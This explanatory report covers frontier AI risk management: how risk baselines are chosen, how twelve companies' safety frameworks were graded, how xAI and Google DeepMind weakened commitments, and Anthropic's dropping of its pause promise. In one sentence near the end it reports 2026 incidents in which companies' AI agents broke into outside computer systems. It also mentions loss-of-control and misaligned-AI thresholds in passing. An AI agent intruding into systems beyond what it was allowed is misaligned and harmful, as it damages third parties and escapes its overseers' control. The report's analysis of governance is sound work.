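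Cyberattacks happen often enough for reviewers to correct a bad estimate. In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the next year's losses hardly change, reviewers can see that something is wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. They intend the method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but had tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They note that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper bound on the risk. It doesn't show whether the true figure is just below that bound or a thousand times lower. The nuclear precedent therefore supports early estimates of cyber risk much better than estimates of the rarest and worst disasters.

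For such cases the risk tiers memo falls back on scenarios, and then on capabilities. With a scenario, a company can still trace how harm would occur and see which safeguard would interrupt it, but it can no longer calculate that the safeguard must remove 64% of the damage. With capabilities alone, it can't trace the path to harm either.

When numbers are usable but rough, Caputo and colleagues want a safety margin that grows with the measurement error and the seriousness of the tier. In the invented example, a cautious company would assume a 6% success rate and build safeguards that remove 84% of the added damage. If the true rate were 2%, the model would add only about $13 million in damage, far less than the tolerance allows. The company would have paid for protection it did not need and probably turned away some legitimate users, which gives it a reason to pay for better estimates.

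### Why the baseline changes the answer

The example counts only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, in this case a world without the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choice of baseline. Murray is one of its many co-authors, though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it. According to the paper, most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline to judge a system's risk before and after safeguards. AI developers use differing baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

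Suppose a rival's model has already raised the expected damage in the invented example from $40 million to $150 million, and the company's new model would raise it to $180 million. That would be $140 million more than in a world without AI, nearly three times the tolerance. But if the baseline already includes the rival's model, the new model would add only $30 million and need no safeguards. If five companies in turn each added $45 million, each would stay within its limit while the total rose by $225 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep".

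The forum's members had made different choices by June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, harms that nobody could have caused with existing tools, including other companies' models. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to disclose the change publicly, confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. The same test result could therefore require different safeguards at companies with the same risk tolerance.

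A fixed baseline prevents risk creep but can hold a company to a limit it cannot meet. If criminals can use the rival's model freely, the new company's safeguards can prevent at most the $30 million in damage that its own model would add, and total damage stays far above the limit. A moving baseline correctly measures what one release changes but leaves nobody responsible for the total. Koessler and colleagues see a further danger if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

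Murray's cyber models use a world with little or no AI as their baseline, so they show the accumulated increase in risk. This baseline becomes harder to estimate every year, as more of the recorded attacks involve AI. A regulator could still measure the industry's total risk against a fixed baseline and use each model's marginal risk to divide the allowed increase among companies. A single company can't do this because it doesn't control its competitors' releases or know what safeguards they will have.

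## Judging what the companies have published

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. In late 2025, Stelling, Murray and four colleagues graded all of them on 65 criteria drawn from the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing the process. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

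Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, one of the smaller developers, scored 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 51%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that most companies could promise much more than they do, because another company has already promised it. They see a possible weakness in this argument, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Such companies may find demanding promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

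The overall ceiling of 51% seems slightly too low. Stelling and colleagues give 28% as the ceiling for analysing risks, which is OpenAI's own score, although Meta described unacceptable harms better and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, set clearer security requirements. The best scores in their appendix, combined using its weights, give a ceiling of about 39% for this area and about 54% overall. This affects their suggestion that companies may score badly on analysing risks because good methods do not yet exist, whereas good methods of governance exist and most companies ignore them. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling, but the gap between the typical company and that ceiling doubles from 11 points to 22.

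### How OpenAI scored on risk tolerance

Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI's 16% was the second-best result, after Meta's 22%.

Most of this score depends on three equally weighted criteria. The first is whether the company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Alongside its highest capability thresholds, it also describes specific disasters, such as a new pathogen that could kill millions. The graders took these as a rough indication of what OpenAI finds unacceptable and gave it 50%. The second criterion is whether the company attaches a probability to each scenario. OpenAI gives no probabilities, but it got 10% for putting rough figures on the harm. The third is whether the company sets a fully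 numerical tolerance that multiplies probability by severity, and OpenAI got 0%.

The three scores average 20%, and this average counts for four-fifths of the result. The other fifth depends on how the company chose its tolerance. OpenAI got zero on that part because the graders found no sign that it had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, or had compared its approach with other industries' norms. The result is therefore four-fifths of 20%, or 16%.

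OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not include a probability, so companies willing to accept very different risks could all adopt it. OpenAI does consider likelihood when its staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders then take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. However, OpenAI has not said how much risk they may accept.

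The other leading developers also describe the harm, if they describe anything, and leave out the odds.

| Company | What its framework treats as unacceptable | Score for setting a tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks above "acceptable levels", which it does not define | 7% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% | 33% |
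| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define | 4% | 20% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% | 16% |

The grading is stricter than the advice behind it. In the short term, Campos and colleagues advise companies to put a probability on a harm described in words. A company that did this perfectly would still get no credit on the third criterion, so it could not score above 73% for its tolerance. A company that used no numbers could not score above 47%. No company came near either limit, so the strictness does not explain the results.

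The stated risk tolerance that Murray and his co-authors call for also has little effect on the ranking. Setting a tolerance counts for less than 9% of the total score, so Anthropic could come first overall while scoring only 7% on this part. The overall scores therefore don't show which companies have said how much risk they accept.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and Stelling and colleagues lowered several of the companies' scores as a result. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the final version, in August, it dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had by then exceeded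 the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One of its thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and dropped their numerical benchmarks. It replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

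Some of these changes may reflect lessons the companies had learned, and two cases are too few to show a trend in the industry. But neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they were correcting mistakes or weakening their commitments. A published risk tolerance would have made this easier to judge. If Google DeepMind had said what chance of disaster its old threshold was meant to allow, critics could have asked whether the new wording still kept to it. The company could have raised the tolerance as well, but it would have had to do so openly.

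Google DeepMind's revision also allowed the company to justify a release partly by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic already had clauses of this kind. Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, but the company promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

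Anthropic's clause had broadened over time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, the company's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

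A company that stated a numerical tolerance but kept such a clause would still have to say which baseline the figure assumed.

### What the scores leave out

The assessment grades companies' documents, not their conduct. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its safety test results, but it released Grok 4 without a report containing them. A company could also earn a good score for a clear capability threshold that was far too high to prevent anything, while another may take precautions that it never publishes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say that only independent auditing could distinguish these cases.

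The graders were not independent of the benchmark either. Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos co-wrote both the scheme that supplied the criteria and the assessment that applied them. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers can dispute it. Two of them reviewed all the scores for consistency, but choosing between 25% and 50% for a vague passage still required judgment.

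Other assessors have reached quite different results. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, with 21% to Google DeepMind's 20%. They graded only the frameworks, and Meta's describes routes to harm in more detail. AI Lab Watch also considered other work, such as safety research and reports on particular models. Neither comparison shows which company manages risk better.

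SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, covered everything the companies had published, including research papers. SaferAI later narrowed the scope because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated, and because large companies publish more than small ones. These are good reasons, but the change means that comparing a company's 2024 rating with its 2025 score doesn't show whether the company improved.

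### Why companies give no figure

Critics with quite different aims have found the same gap. Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer, writing for MIRI but giving their own views, examined five frameworks in versions up to March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They want each framework to set out a process that produces probabilities for known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards, though they don't insist that the number appear in the framework itself. They expect critics to attack any figure a company publishes, and say this is largely the reason to publish one.

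Stelling and colleagues want better frameworks. The MIRI writers believe that creating artificial superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster. They suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because these would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. They offer no internal documents to support this, although the incentive they describe is real.

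Another reason the companies give is that the science is immature. Google DeepMind attaches no limit on acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) because it considers those thresholds exploratory. Cohere excludes the danger of AI acting autonomously because it is unconvinced by studies of how likely that danger is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand the capability well enough.

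Immature science explains why companies' risk estimates are uncertain better than it explains why they haven't set a limit. A company that can't tell whether the chance of losing control of its model is 0.1% or 10% can still say that 10% would be too much. The MIRI writers make a similar argument about persuasion. They would accept Anthropic excluding it if the company could show that the risk was below some stated percentage, but not because the company doesn't understand the risk.

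### Anthropic gives up the promise

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, released on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) removed this promise and the implied commitment to pause if it could not keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains why. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

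The old capability thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating its own research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. This weakens the argument that companies should rely on capability thresholds because they can measure capabilities reliably. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require costly safeguards or even a pause. A risk tolerance would give a company a similar incentive to underestimate the risk.

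The new policy has two sets of measures. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Some of the measures in the second set used to be Anthropic's own commitments.

Even Anthropic's recommendations for the industry give no probability. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic describes the severity fairly clearly, as consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such harm, but someone would still have to decide whether an increase from a 1% to a 2% chance was significant.

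Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic says on its page of policy updates that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy itself does not require a probability.

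Much of this is close to what Murray asks for in his essays, because Anthropic now has to explain how capabilities, attackers and safeguards combine to produce a risk. But it moves away from the main proposal in his co-authored papers, since Anthropic will assess the risk and then decide whether to accept it, without setting a limit beforehand. The chief executive and another senior employee normally make that decision, and they can weigh the benefits of a model the company wants to sell.

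One commitment to wait remains. If Anthropic develops a model that could automate its research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it would not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest.

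Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would ever pause, and the competitor clause had always allowed it to avoid doing so. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, since it has to submit a report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a very capable model and leaves out important information. Version 3.2 later allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review too.

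Their argument for honesty is sound, but Anthropic could have been honest and still stated a limit. For instance, it could have said that it considers a 1% annual chance of a given catastrophe unacceptable, but might exceed that level if competitors did. Readers of a Risk Report would then know when the company had exceeded the risk it considered acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues finished revising their study after the release but did not rescore Anthropic. They note that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but add that it explained its changes publicly and in detail, while xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain theirs. Murray appears to have published no separate comment on the new policy or on the 2026 incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

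### What the law adds

Two jurisdictions, one of them the EU, have given frameworks some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Stelling and colleagues say some of the Code's provisions resemble their own criteria. They did not check the frameworks against the Code, so a low score from them does not show that a company is breaking it.

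California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is very small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI calls severe harm. Anthropic has published a separate framework to meet its legal obligations, so breaking a commitment in its better-known policy might not lead to a fine.

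A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises can also discourage precise ones. If a company published a limit of 1% but estimated its risk at 2%, the state would have a clear case against it. A company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable" could argue that 2% was acceptable. If a regulator set the limit instead, as Campos and colleagues would prefer, a company could not protect itself by leaving the number out.
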